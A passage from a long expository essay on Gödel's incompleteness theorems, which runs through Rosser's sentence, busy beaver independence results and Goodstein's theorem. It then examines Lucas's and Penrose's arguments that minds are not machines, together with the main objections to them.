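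In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption by changing the formula for provability. A statement is provable in Rosser's sense if it has a proof and no proof of its negation has a smaller code. In a consistent system, the same statements are provable in Rosser's sense as in the ordinary sense. The earlier construction then gives a sentence R that F proves equivalent to the statement "R is not provable in Rosser's sense".

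Suppose that F is consistent and proves R, and that the proof has code n. F can then prove that no number below n is the code of a proof of "not R". It therefore proves that R is provable in Rosser's sense, which refutes R. Suppose instead that F refutes R, and that the refutation has code m. F can then prove that no number up to m is the code of a proof of R. Any proof of R would have a larger code than the refutation and so would not count. F therefore proves that R is not provable in Rosser's sense, which proves R. Both cases contradict the consistency of F, so F can neither prove nor refute R.

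### A shorter proof from the halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any Turing machine and any input, whether the machine will eventually halt. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no machine can do this in every case. Suppose a machine H could. Someone could then build another machine, D, which takes the description of a machine M and uses H to determine whether M halts when given its own description. If M halts, D runs forever, and if M doesn't, D halts. When D receives its own description, it halts if and only if it doesn't halt. This is impossible, so H cannot exist.

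Incompleteness follows from the fact that no procedure solves the halting problem. We can try to find out whether a machine M halts on a blank tape by running M while listing the theorems of a consistent system F, and stopping when M halts or "M never halts" appears on the list. Such a theorem is always correct, because if M did halt, F could also prove that by working through M's steps, and F would be inconsistent. If F had such a theorem for every machine that runs forever, this procedure would solve the halting problem for blank tapes, which is as hard as the general problem. So some machine runs forever although F cannot prove it. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives a one-line version of this argument.

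If F is also 1-consistent, it cannot prove the false statement that this machine halts, so F can neither prove nor disprove it. The argument is easier than Gödel's, but it relies on Turing's result, and in this form it doesn't identify the machine. Gödel's proof shows how to write down, for any suitable system, a sentence that the system cannot prove.

### The second theorem

The second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. F must contain slightly more arithmetic for this than for the first theorem, but PA has more than enough. Let Con(F) be the statement "not Prov(0 = 1)", where "0 = 1" stands for its code. This is a reasonable way to express consistency because a system with enough arithmetic proves 0 = 1 if and only if it is inconsistent.

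The argument that a consistent F cannot prove G(F) is simple enough for F to carry out:

1. F proves that if G(F) is provable, then "G(F) is provable" is also provable.
2. F proves that if G(F) is provable, then "G(F) is not provable" is also provable.
3. So F proves that if G(F) is provable, a contradiction is provable, and hence 0 = 1 is too.
4. Turning this around, F proves that if F is consistent, G(F) is not provable. G(F) is equivalent to its own unprovability, so F proves "if Con(F), then G(F)".

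F can prove that Con(F) implies G(F), so if it could also prove Con(F), it could prove G(F). By the first theorem, a consistent F cannot prove G(F), so it cannot prove Con(F) either.

Whether F can prove its own consistency depends on how F expresses consistency. With Rosser's version of provability, F can easily prove that 0 = 1 is not provable. F has a proof that 0 is not equal to 1, and it can check that no proof of 0 = 1 has a smaller code. Rosser's definition doesn't count any proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code. This doesn't show that F is consistent, because such a proof could still exist.

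A proof within F that F is consistent would be weak evidence, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. A proof in another system can be more informative. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using a form of induction that goes beyond Peano arithmetic. Löb's theorem, a generalisation of Gödel's second theorem published in 1955, matters for machines that reason about improving themselves.

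### Knowing that the Gödel sentence is true

Gödel's proof shows that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can also prove this conditional, so someone who has followed the proof and knows nothing else about F has not found a truth that F cannot prove. To assert G(F) itself, they must also know that F is consistent. Lucas's argument that minds are not machines depends on whether people can know this.

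Most mathematicians would say they know that PA is consistent, because its axioms seem plainly true of the whole numbers and true statements cannot contradict one another. But this is only a reason to trust PA in particular. No mechanical method can test every system for consistency. For any Turing machine M, add to PA the axiom "M never halts". If M halts, PA can prove that it does, so the new system is inconsistent. If M runs forever, all the axioms are true, so the system is consistent. A general test for consistency would therefore solve the halting problem.

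Experts can also be wrong about their own systems. In July 1932 the logician Alonzo Church wrote to Gödel suggesting that the incompleteness results would not apply to a system Church had devised. Rosser and Stephen Kleene later proved that this system was inconsistent. An inconsistent F proves every statement, including G(F), so G(F) is false. A person who accepts Gödel sentences without checking that the systems are consistent will therefore sometimes accept falsehoods.

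In a 1951 lecture, which Koellner analyses, Gödel argued that if someone knows with mathematical certainty that the axioms of the formal system F are correct, they also know something F cannot prove, namely that F is consistent.

### Adding the missing truth

If F is sound, adding G(F) as an axiom gives a new system, F₁, that is also sound but still incomplete. F₁ proves G(F) in one line. But F₁ is still a formal system with enough arithmetic, so it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, G(F₁), which is about what is provable in F₁. Adding that sentence gives F₂, which cannot prove G(F₂), and so on.

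Adding infinitely many Gödel sentences at once doesn't make the system complete either. A machine can generate the sequence G(F), G(F₁), G(F₂) and so on, so the system that includes them all is still a formal system and has another Gödel sentence. Taking every truth of arithmetic as an axiom would avoid incompleteness, but the result would not be a formal system, because no machine can recognise all and only those truths.

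Mathematicians usually extend a system by adding more powerful concepts rather than Gödel sentences. Second-order arithmetic, which deals with both numbers and sets of numbers, proves that PA is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency. Third-order arithmetic, which adds sets of those sets, proves that second-order arithmetic is consistent but also cannot prove its own consistency, and the same pattern continues at higher orders.

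### Examples people can understand

Gödel sentences are too long and artificial to be interesting in themselves. Goodstein's theorem is a more natural example of a true statement that PA cannot prove. Start with a whole number, such as 4, and write it in powers of 2, including any exponents: 4 = 2^2. Replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1, which gives 3^3 − 1 = 26. Write 26 in powers of 3, replace every 3 with 4, and subtract 1 to get 41. Continue with 5, 6 and so on.

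If the starting number is 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. If it is 4, the sequence begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for a very long time before it reaches 0. The number of steps this takes has more than 121 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number.

His proof replaces the changing base (2, then 3, then 4) with an infinite number. Changing the base then has no effect, while subtracting 1 always makes the result smaller, and a decreasing sequence of these infinite numbers must end after finitely many steps. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. PA can prove that the sequence reaches 0 from any particular starting number, because a long enough calculation would confirm it, but it cannot prove that this holds for every starting number.

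Unprovable statements can also concern equations. The equation x² + y² = 3 has no solution in whole numbers, which is easy to prove. But for every 1-consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, some equation of this kind (using only whole numbers, addition and multiplication) has no whole-number solution, and the system cannot prove that it has none.

Researchers have built explicit Turing machines that search through every possible proof in set theory and halt if they find a proof of 0 = 1. If set theory is consistent, such a machine runs forever, but set theory cannot prove that it does, because this would amount to proving its own consistency. If set theory is also sound, it cannot prove that the machine halts either.

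Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first explicit machine of this general kind in 2016, with 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a community-edited page, the record was 432 states in August 2025 and fell four times in October 2026. Vladimir Reshetnikov set the current record of 215 states on 21 October, with a formal proof written with help from the AI model Claude. The machine uses two symbols, so 430 instructions describe it completely. The axiom of choice makes no difference to the result.

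Because of these machines, set theory also cannot prove the values of some specific numbers. In 1962 Tibor Radó defined the busy beaver number BB(n) as the largest number of steps that any halting machine with n states takes when it starts on a blank tape. BB(4) is 107 and BB(5) is 47,176,870. If set theory could prove the value of BB(215), it could also settle whether the 215-state machine halts, because a 215-state machine still running after BB(215) steps will never halt. Set theory therefore cannot prove the value of BB(215), or even that it is below any particular number, as *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) explains for numbers of this kind.

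The smallest n for which set theory cannot determine BB(n) is from 6 to 215. Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20, and that the corresponding number for Peano arithmetic is at most 10.

### Common misreadings

Wolchover (2026) writes in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* that no formal system of mathematics can ever be complete, which is true of systems with enough arithmetic but not of some useful systems with less. Presburger arithmetic, which covers addition of whole numbers but not multiplication, is complete. Alfred Tarski proved that standard formal systems for Euclidean geometry and for the real numbers are complete too. The system for real numbers includes both addition and multiplication, but its language cannot define which numbers are whole, so Gödel's coding doesn't work there. For each of these systems, a machine can decide whether any given statement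 is a theorem.

A statement is unprovable only in a particular system, and every statement is provable in some other system, if only one that has it as an axiom. It is therefore a mistake to think that Gödel found truths that nobody could ever prove. Goodstein's theorem, for example, is unprovable in PA, but Goodstein proved it. A truth that set theory cannot prove is harder to dismiss, because proving it would require methods beyond those of ordinary mathematics, and mathematicians might not agree on the new axioms.

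A statement can also be undecidable in a system without anyone knowing whether it is true. One example is the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that standard set theory, if consistent, can neither refute nor prove it. By contrast, anyone who knows that F is consistent can conclude that G(F) is true.

Neither theorem is about minds, so applying them to people requires extra premises. These might be that people's mathematical beliefs are consistent, or that people can recognise the consistency of any consistent system.

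## Lucas's argument that minds are not machines

Turing considered a similar argument eleven years before Lucas published his. Turing (1950) proposed a test of machine intelligence in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He expected the objection that mathematical logic proves machines have a weakness that people do not share.

In his example, someone describes a machine R to another machine, Q, and asks, "Will R ever say yes?" R works out how Q would answer this question, and says yes if Q would answer no. If Q would answer yes or never answer, R never says yes. Q must therefore either give a wrong answer or give none.

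Turing replied that people had claimed, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. He accepted that anyone who catches a machine giving the wrong answer will feel superior. But people often give wrong answers too, and a person who has caught one machine's mistake has not beaten all machines at once. That sense of superiority is also harder to justify when Q never answers. The correct answer is then no, but a person can be sure of it only by knowing that Q will never answer.

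The logician Emil Post wrote in 1941 that once someone has made a logic machine, people can prove a theorem that it does not prove. But Krajewski (2020) recounts in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* that Post rejected the conclusion that man is not a machine, and claimed only that people cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking they can. Ernest Nagel and James Newman were less cautious in their popular book *Gödel's Proof* (1958), writing that the brain's rules of operation appear to be far more powerful than those of the artificial machines then conceived.

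Hilary Putnam, reviewing the book in 1960, called this a "misapplication of Gödel's theorem, pure and simple". Suppose that a machine T can prove exactly the mathematics that a certain person can. Both the person and T can prove that if T is consistent, T's Gödel sentence is true. To prove the Gödel sentence itself, the person would have to prove that T is consistent, and Gödel's theorems give no reason to think that the person can. Nagel and Newman complained that Putnam had dogmatically assumed that T could construct every consistency proof a person could. But Putnam did not need that assumption, because Nagel and Newman were claiming a difference between people and machines, so they had to show that a person could find a proof that T could not.

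### Lucas's premises

Putnam had also put his objection to Lucas, in a bar in Princeton, and Lucas thought he could meet it. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, set out to refute mechanism, the thesis that the mathematical output of the human mind could be that of some Turing machine. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every machine corresponds to a formal system, whose theorems are the statements that the machine can produce as true.
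2. If this system is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence, so the machine cannot produce that sentence as true.
3. A human being can see that the Gödel sentence is true.
4. So the human being is not that machine.

Lucas supports the first premise by arguing that a machine has finitely many parts, and so finitely many kinds of operation and built-in assumptions. Anyone with enough paper could write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules of inference, and each run of the machine would then correspond to a proof. A random element, such as radioactive decay, makes no difference as long as it only chooses between permitted steps. The second premise applies Gödel's first theorem. Lucas thinks a model of the mind has to meet both of the theorem's conditions, because people can do arithmetic and an inconsistent machine would assert everything.

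The argument does not depend on which machine is chosen, so Lucas concludes that no machine is equivalent to a human mind. He does not claim that minds are better. Machines outdo people in many ways, and he admits that the questions on which they fail are trivial, but one difference is enough to show that a mind and a machine are not the same. In reply to Turing, he says that he does not have to beat every machine at once. He compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first names a definite machine and Lucas then finds something it cannot do. If the mechanist adds the missing Gödel sentence to the machine, the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence.

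In a 1990 lecture, republished as *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), Lucas called his argument a schema for refuting each proposed machine in turn. The first part is a strict proof addressed to a mechanist who has named a particular machine. The second is what he called a "hand-waving positive argument" that a similar refutation will always be available. Only the second part leads to the conclusion that no machine could match a mind, and by his own description it is not a proof.

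### From machines to formal systems

A Turing machine prints strings of symbols, and somebody has to decide which statements they stand for. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen therefore objects, in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, that it is strictly nonsense to speak of "the Gödel sentence of a machine". Suppose a machine prints the code numbers of all the theorems of Robinson arithmetic. If set theory is consistent, there is another mechanical way of coding statements under which the same numbers stand for the theorems of set theory. The machine cannot produce the Gödel sentence of Robinson arithmetic under the first coding, but it can under the second, because set theory proves that sentence.

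This is easy to fix by using one coding throughout, as Raatikainen accepts. Other critics, including the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, found a second ambiguity in Lucas's phrase "produce as true", because machines produce symbols while people understand and accept statements. Krajewski avoids this ambiguity by imagining a green light that comes on whenever the machine puts a statement forward as true, whether or not it understands anything. If Lucas insisted that only people can grasp truth, he would be assuming the difference he wants to prove.

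The premise is harder to repair for machines that revise their axioms. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements as provisional axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas answered that such a machine must revise its axioms either at random or by rules, and that if it follows rules, the Gödel method still applies to it.

That is wrong about the machine's final beliefs. Consider a machine that goes through all formal systems, asserts that each one is consistent, and retracts the assertion if it ever finds a proof of 0 = 1 in that system. It revises its answer about each system at most once and always ends up right, so its final beliefs include every true statement that a system is consistent. Gödel's theorem in its usual form does not apply to these beliefs, because no machine can list exactly them without ever retracting one. The machine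 cannot be certain which of its beliefs are final, but mathematicians who revise their axioms are in the same position. Putnam made the general point in 1995, when he wrote that programs that can change their minds are not the kind to which Gödel's theorem applies.

Lucas never claimed that artificial minds are impossible. In a 1996 talk, published as *The Gödelian Argument* (2003), he repeats that people might one day create something out of silicon with a mind of its own. In his 1961 paper, he wrote that a machine complex enough to acquire a mind would no longer be a machine. On that definition, even if his argument fully succeeded, it would limit only systems that follow fixed rules, and some of the dispute would be about what to call a machine.

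### Knowing that the machine is consistent

Putnam's objection to Nagel and Newman applies equally to Lucas's third premise. Lucas responds by giving the mechanist's machine two tests. He first asks the mechanist whether the machine is consistent. If the mechanist cannot vouch for that, the machine fails because it is not a serious model of a mind. If the mechanist does vouch for it, Lucas infers that the machine's Gödel sentence is true, and the machine fails the second test because it cannot prove that sentence. Lucas could also ask whether the machine can prove its Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent. If it can't, it is consistent, because an inconsistent machine could prove everything, and so the Gödel sentence is true.

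But Lucas relies on the mechanist to tell him that the machine is consistent. If someone told the machine this too, and it accepted it as a new axiom, it could also derive the Gödel sentence, because it can already prove that the sentence follows from its consistency. Adding the axiom would make it a different machine, but Lucas has also learned something new. The comparison is unfair because only Lucas is given this information.

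The mechanist may not know whether the machine is consistent either. Krajewski points out that no machine can list all the consistent machines and no others. So if Lucas requires mechanists always to know whether their machines are consistent, he assumes they can do something no machine can, which is what he is supposed to be proving. Lucas replies that people can sometimes tell. Gentzen, for example, proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But the mechanist's machine may be one whose consistency nobody has established.

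Krajewski's example in 2020 was New Foundations, a version of set theory that the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. Logicians could follow Gödel's proof, but for more than eighty years they did not know whether this system was consistent, and so whether its Gödel sentence was true. Randall Holmes found a proof of consistency, which Sky Wilshaw checked by computer in 2024. Looking at the system from outside did not by itself show that it was consistent, and proving it took decades of ordinary mathematics.

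Lucas originally claimed that people can see the truth of the Gödel sentence of any consistent machine that does arithmetic. Raatikainen shows how much that would require. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Adding it to Robinson arithmetic as an axiom gives a system that is consistent if and only if the conjecture is true, for the same reason as with the axiom "M never halts". Anyone who could recognise every consistent system could therefore settle the conjecture, which has been open since 1742. They could also settle every other claim that all numbers pass some mechanical check.

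Raatikainen thinks that people are more confident in the consistency of some theories than others. They are certain about Robinson arithmetic, almost as certain about Peano arithmetic, and less certain about set theory. For the most powerful extensions of set theory, the main evidence of consistency may be that nobody has found a contradiction yet. This seems to describe mathematicians much better than Lucas's account, which would require them to be as sure of every such Gödel sentence as they are that 2 + 2 = 4.

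### Inconsistent minds

Lucas's argument doesn't work against an inconsistent machine, because an inconsistent system proves its own Gödel sentence. If people are inconsistent, such a machine could match them. Lucas replies that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". He argues that people drop at least one of two contradictory beliefs once they notice the conflict, while an inconsistent machine would affirm both, along with every other statement.

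But a machine does not have to behave like that. A program can stop when it meets a contradiction and revise its assumptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* also mentions paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement. A contradiction may also be so well hidden that nobody ever draws a conclusion from it. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, published a system and had worked on it for years when Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

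Lucas grants that his argument cannot defeat someone who says that people are deeply inconsistent machines. He answers that this position is self-defeating, because if reason is inconsistent, nobody can argue rationally for mechanism or anything else. That does not follow, because a reasoner with one deeply buried contradiction could still be reliable about most things, including the evidence for mechanism. Large programs with hidden bugs give correct results every day, and mathematicians went on proving correct theorems after Russell found a contradiction in naive set theory.

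Lucas also replies that people can know they are consistent without being infallible. A man with good reasons can say that he knows something while admitting that he might conceivably be wrong. This is a sensible account of knowledge, but it undermines the comparison with machines. Gödel's second theorem prevents a consistent machine from *proving* its own consistency, but not from concluding, on good but imperfect evidence, that it is probably consistent. By Lucas's own standard, that should count as knowing it.

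Lucas took some comfort in his critics' disagreement about where he goes wrong. Some say that people might be consistent machines that can't prove their own consistency, and others that people might be inconsistent machines. But as Krajewski notes, people are either consistent or inconsistent, and Lucas faces an objection either way. Krajewski finds it very implausible that people are hopelessly inconsistent, so the first objection matters more to him.

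### Unknown machines

A person has to know a machine's program to write down its Gödel sentence. Benacerraf argued in 1967 that people might be machines whose programs are too complicated for them to understand. If so, Lucas could know how to construct Gödel sentences in general but be unable to construct his own.

Lucas thinks it is the mechanist's job to produce the program. He says that if he is a Turing machine, he must be a definite one rather than "just an abstract idea" of one, and it must be possible in principle to identify which. If the printout is enormous, every mathematician in the world could help him analyse it, and so could computers. The philosopher Michael Dummett had suggested the help from mathematicians when Lucas read his original paper in Oxford in 1959.

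Lucas is talking about what is possible in principle, so the size of the task is not a serious problem for his argument. The real difficulty is that mechanism is only the claim that some machine has the same mathematical output as the mind. A person can have good reason to believe this without being able to say which machine it is, just as anyone can know that a safe has a combination without knowing the combination. Lucas could show that he differs from every machine a mechanist ever named and still be equivalent to one that nobody had named.

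Krajewski imagines a civilisation of robots on the Moon that evolves for many generations and eventually produces Luke, a robot whose mathematical abilities exactly match Lucas's. Nobody designed Luke, and his program is too intricate for anyone to analyse. Lucas could say that if Luke is consistent, Luke's Gödel sentence is true, but he could not prove that Luke is consistent. Luke could say the same about Lucas, and might well conclude that he was better than any human.

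If Lucas had a complete printout of his program, he could construct its Gödel sentence, perhaps with a great deal of help, but he would still face Putnam's problem of finding out whether the program was consistent.

### Lewis and Whiteley on the limits of Lucas

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis tried to work out exactly which truths Lucas would have to know. He started with Peano arithmetic and added a rule that lets anyone who has established a set of statements conclude that the set is consistent. Since true statements cannot contradict one another, this rule leads only from truths to truths. Lewis called everything that can be derived this way "Lucas arithmetic". No machine can list exactly the statements of Lucas arithmetic, because the rule would then apply to the machine's own list. The list would have to include the statement that it is consistent, which is impossible by Gödel's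 second theorem.

If Lucas could verify every statement in Lucas arithmetic, he would not be a machine. Lewis objects that Lucas gives no reason to think he can. The rule may require him to recognise that every member of an infinite set of statements is already established, and a machine can verify some of these statements as well as he can.

The difficulty grows as the steps continue. Infinitely many extensions of Peano arithmetic can be combined into one system, which can then be extended by adding the statement that it is consistent. To keep track, a person needs names for transfinite ordinals, which continue the counting sequence past all the whole numbers. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene proved that no mechanical method can name all the ordinals needed. Douglas Hofstadter concluded in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any human being would eventually be unable to continue.

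Lucas objects that Hofstadter assumes minds have the same limits as machines. He says that when the standard names run out, people invent new ones by ingenuity rather than by following a rule, and that he only needs to go one step beyond whatever machine the mechanist has described. He is right that Hofstadter has not proved that people run out of names. But to refute every possible machine, Lucas needs people to be able to go on inventing names forever. Nobody has proved that they can, and it does not follow from Gödel's theorem.

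Another reply to Lucas was that he is subject to the same kind of limit himself. C. H. Whiteley, who described the argument in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962) as looking like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick", proposed this sentence:

Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence.

If Lucas asserts the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", he is saying that he is inconsistent in asserting it. If he is consistent, he cannot assert it, so it is true. Everyone else can consistently say that it is true, and so can a machine.

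Lucas could answer with what he says about the liar paradox, "This statement is untrue". He thinks people can dismiss that statement as viciously self-referential, whereas Gödel's sentence is a definite claim about numbers. Whiteley's sentence is not about numbers either, so it does not show that Lucas misses any mathematical truth, let alone that he is a machine. It does show that merely being a different person can be enough to recognise a truth that Lucas cannot assert. Lucas has to show that he stands outside every machine as Whiteley stands outside him, and he cannot assume this of the machine that he may himself be.

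### Real and idealised minds

David Boyer pointed out in 1983 that Lucas will say only a finite amount in his life, so a machine could store and print all of it. Lucas replied that this would be like making a film of his whole life after his death. A model of the mind has to match what a living person could do, including things they never do. This seems right, since a recording of a pianist's concerts is not a model of the ability to play the piano.

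Daniel Dennett objected that people are not theorem-proving machines. They joke, make slips of the tongue, speak several languages, and contradict themselves both deliberately and by accident. Lucas answers that a machine that represents a person must also represent their arithmetic, and he asks why anyone should believe that a machine represents a graduate if it cannot pass a school mathematics exam. His reply is fair, but it does not yet give the person a formal system, because someone still has to decide which of the person's statements are serious assertions and which are slips. Dismissing every contradictory statement as a slip would make the person consistent by definition.

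Both of Lucas's replies rely on an idealised mind, a human mathematician imagined without limits of lifespan, memory or attention. He needs this idealisation because a real person could not read the description of a machine as complicated as the brain. The brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections between nerve cells, and reading about one connection per second would take about three million years. But nobody can observe an idealised mind, so its abilities depend on which human limits the philosopher chooses to remove. A machine can match a mind that has unlimited time but applies a fixed set of rules, but not one that can always invent a correct new rule. Gödel's theorems do not determine which is the right way to idealise people.

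Stewart Shapiro concluded in 1998 that no plausible version of mechanism is precise enough for the incompleteness theorems to undermine it. Kashtan (2020), in *Diagonal Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, remarks that this should not comfort mechanists, who presumably want their view to be right, not just too vague to refute. Shapiro's conclusion is more damaging to Lucas, though, because he claims to refute mechanism mathematically, which requires a precise thesis to refute.

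### Why a general rule fails

Lucas's critics mostly attack one premise at a time. Krajewski's *inconsistency theorem* shows that something is wrong with the whole method if it follows a general rule. Imagine a rule for answering mechanists. Someone names a machine, and the rule gives a statement of arithmetic in reply. Krajewski makes three assumptions:

1. The rule is mechanical, so a computer could work out each reply.
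2. The rule gives a reply to every consistent machine, and possibly to some inconsistent ones.
3. The reply to a consistent machine is a statement that the machine does not produce.

He then proves that the replies, taken together, are inconsistent. Suppose they were consistent. Because the rule is mechanical, some machine K could go through all machines and print every reply the rule gives. K would then be consistent, so the rule would give a reply to K that K does not print. But K prints every reply, so the replies cannot be consistent.

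The theorem holds whether or not the replies are Gödel sentences, or even true, so a cleverer kind of reply would not help. Replying only to consistent machines would not help either, because no mechanical rule can pick out exactly those machines. Any mechanical rule that replies to every consistent machine will also reply to some inconsistent ones, and if the replies are Gödel sentences, the replies to inconsistent machines will be false.

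Lucas can escape by denying the first assumption. In 1990 he distinguished between an exact argument that a machine could carry out and "a certain style of arguing" that people understand and adapt to each new case. He said reasonable people can be confident of always finding a suitable version, even though they cannot prove this to a determined mechanist. Krajewski's theorem does not refute this, because it applies only to mechanical rules. But if Lucas says that his skill in choosing replies is not mechanical, he is assuming that the mind can do something no machine can, so he can no longer claim to have derived that conclusion from Gödel's theorem.

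### What survives

One version of mechanism does not survive. Raatikainen describes a mechanist who names a particular formal system F and claims to know, with mathematical certainty, both that F captures everything people can prove and that F is consistent. For a single idealised person, the contradiction arises as follows:

1. She knows that F proves exactly the arithmetic that she can prove.
2. She knows that F is consistent.
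3. By following Gödel's proof, she can therefore prove G(F).
4. Since F proves whatever she can prove in arithmetic, F proves G(F) too.
5. A consistent F cannot prove G(F), so F is inconsistent, which contradicts step 2.

So she cannot be certain both that she is a particular machine and that this machine is consistent. If she is certain that all her proofs are correct, she can never become certain which machine she is, because she could then conclude that this machine is consistent.

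But she could be a machine without knowing which one. She could also have strong scientific evidence that F describes her mathematical abilities, and trust F as mathematicians trust set theory, without being able to prove that F is consistent. Another person could know both that F describes her abilities and that F is consistent without contradiction, as long as that person could prove something that she could not.

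## Penrose's two arguments

Roger Penrose grants that people might be machines without knowing which machines they are, but he finds the idea far-fetched. His doubts about machine minds go back to 1952 or 1953, when he sat in on a logic course as a graduate student at Cambridge. He had feared that Gödel's theorem put some truths beyond human reason, but he learned that it shows how to go beyond any system of rules, as long as one can trust the rules. Penrose defended this view in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and, at much greater length, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The journal *Psyche* published nine commentaries on the second book, and Penrose (1996) answered them in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*.

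### The argument from the halting problem

Penrose's first argument uses Turing's halting problem. He numbers all computer programs and writes C_q(n) for the computation that program q performs on the number n. He then supposes that mathematicians have a procedure, A, for showing that computations never halt. Given the pair (q, n), A halts only if C_q(n) runs forever, which is what makes it sound. It need not halt for every computation that runs forever.

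For example, A could run C_q(n) step by step, record the complete state of the computer after each step, and halt if a state recurs. A computer that returns to an earlier state must repeat the same loop forever. This procedure makes no mistakes, but it misses a program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on, because that program never returns to an earlier state.

Penrose then applies A to its own code:

1. Give A the same number twice. The computation A(n, n) depends only on n, so it is on the list of programs as, say, program k. A(n, n) is therefore the same computation as C_k(n).
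2. Let n be k. Then A(k, k) is the same computation as C_k(k).
3. If A(k, k) halted, C_k(k) would run forever, because A is sound. But they are the same computation, so this is impossible.
4. So C_k(k) runs forever, and A never reports it.

Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow these steps and conclude that C_k(k) never halts. If mathematicians relied on A alone and knew that it was sound, they could therefore establish something that A could not. Penrose concludes that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true.

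His critics mostly accept this. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, notes that the underlying theorem is very close to one that Stephen Kleene proved in 1943. McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, calls the conclusion "correct but harmless to AI research". Mathematicians might be using an unsound procedure, or a sound one that they can't recognise as sound.

The philosopher David Chalmers adds in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that supporters of AI should expect this result. A formal system F that captured human reasoning would probably be as complicated as the brain, so it would hardly be surprising if people couldn't prove it consistent.

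### Could people fail to recognise their own methods?

Penrose thinks it would be very surprising. He argues that mathematicians would see that each of F's axioms was true. He thinks they would also see that each rule was valid, because they could not plausibly rely on rules they find "fundamentally dubious" and yet always reach the truth.

Chalmers replies that F could come from a simulation of an entire brain, which takes in a statement, runs for a while and answers yes or no. The equivalent axioms and rules may be about as complicated as the program, unlike those in a logic textbook.

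Hilary Putnam (1995), in his review *Shadows of the mind*, imagines a program that fills a volume the size of the New York telephone book. The program corresponds to a formal system with the rule "run this program, and write down as a theorem any sentence it outputs". Mathematicians might accept every proof the program produced and still have no way of knowing that it would never produce a bad one. According to Putnam, Penrose overlooks programs like this, which people can write down but not understand, and considers only programs that are simple enough to understand or too long to write down.

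Penrose's first argument has a serious gap. Trusting every step in a proof is different from trusting a program that generates proofs, and only trusting the program would let people establish the truth that the program cannot prove.

Penrose also doubts that natural selection could have produced such a program. The program would have to answer questions that standard set theory cannot settle, such as whether standard set theory is consistent, and the ability to answer those did not help our ancestors survive. He thinks natural selection must have favoured a general ability to understand. That is plausible, but a general ability to learn and reason could be computational.

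Penrose replies that if understanding is a simple computational procedure, people could know that procedure, and the first argument would apply to it. But a simple learning procedure can produce something very complicated after years of experience. He answers that AI researchers would at least know the learning procedure, and could in principle use it to construct the formal system corresponding to a trained robot. They still wouldn't know that the system was sound, so Penrose needs a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on inspecting it.

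### The new argument

Penrose meant the second argument in *Shadows of the Mind* to supply that reason, and he was puzzled that only Chalmers, of the nine commentators, discussed it in detail. The speaker in the argument is an idealised mathematician, and "I am F" is short for "the formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle use".

1. Suppose that I am F.
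2. I know that my methods of proof are sound, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. On this supposition the new axiom is true, so F′ is also sound.
4. So the Gödel sentence of F′, G(F′), is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just worked out G(F′) from the supposition that I am F. F′ should be able to prove everything I can work out from that supposition, so it should be able to prove G(F′).
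6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to every other formal system.

Without the extra axiom, the argument would show only that someone who assumes "I am F" can prove G(F). That would not be a contradiction, because the assumption is information that F lacks. F′ has the same information as the person, so the comparison is fair, unlike Lucas's.

The mathematician also never has to read F, so F's length doesn't matter. Chalmers finds this argument much more challenging than the first. If it worked, people could not even discover through brain research that a particular program captured their mathematical ability. In Chalmers's version, the mathematician starts from "I know that I am F", while Penrose insists that merely supposing "I am F" is enough.

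Penrose tells a story in his book about a robot mathematician that follows this reasoning, cannot give up its belief that it is infallible, and goes mad. McDermott thinks the robot would find it less traumatic to admit that it must occasionally make mistakes. He argues that even if people believe their reasoning runs on a program, that gives them no reason to believe its conclusions are always true. A computer can follow its program perfectly while printing "P and not-P" in response to every statement P. If someone showed McDermott a program and claimed it was him, he would expect it to be wrong sometimes.

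This is a good objection if F describes an actual person, but the new argument is about ideal methods of proof. Penrose says the whole point of such methods is that they "instil belief", so mathematicians who thought F captured all these methods would have to trust F. The argument then depends on how sure mathematicians can be that their own methods are sound.

### Certainty about one's own soundness

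Chalmers argues that complete certainty on this point is impossible for any reasoner, whether or not it is a machine. Daryl McCullough, another of the commentators, had suggested the argument to him. Write B(X) for "I am certain of X". Chalmers makes four assumptions:

- (a) If I can establish X, I can also establish B(X).
- (b) I know that if I am certain of X and of "if X, then Y", I am certain of Y.
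- (c) I know that if I am certain of X, I am certain that I am certain of it.
- (d) I can establish that I am never certain of a contradiction.

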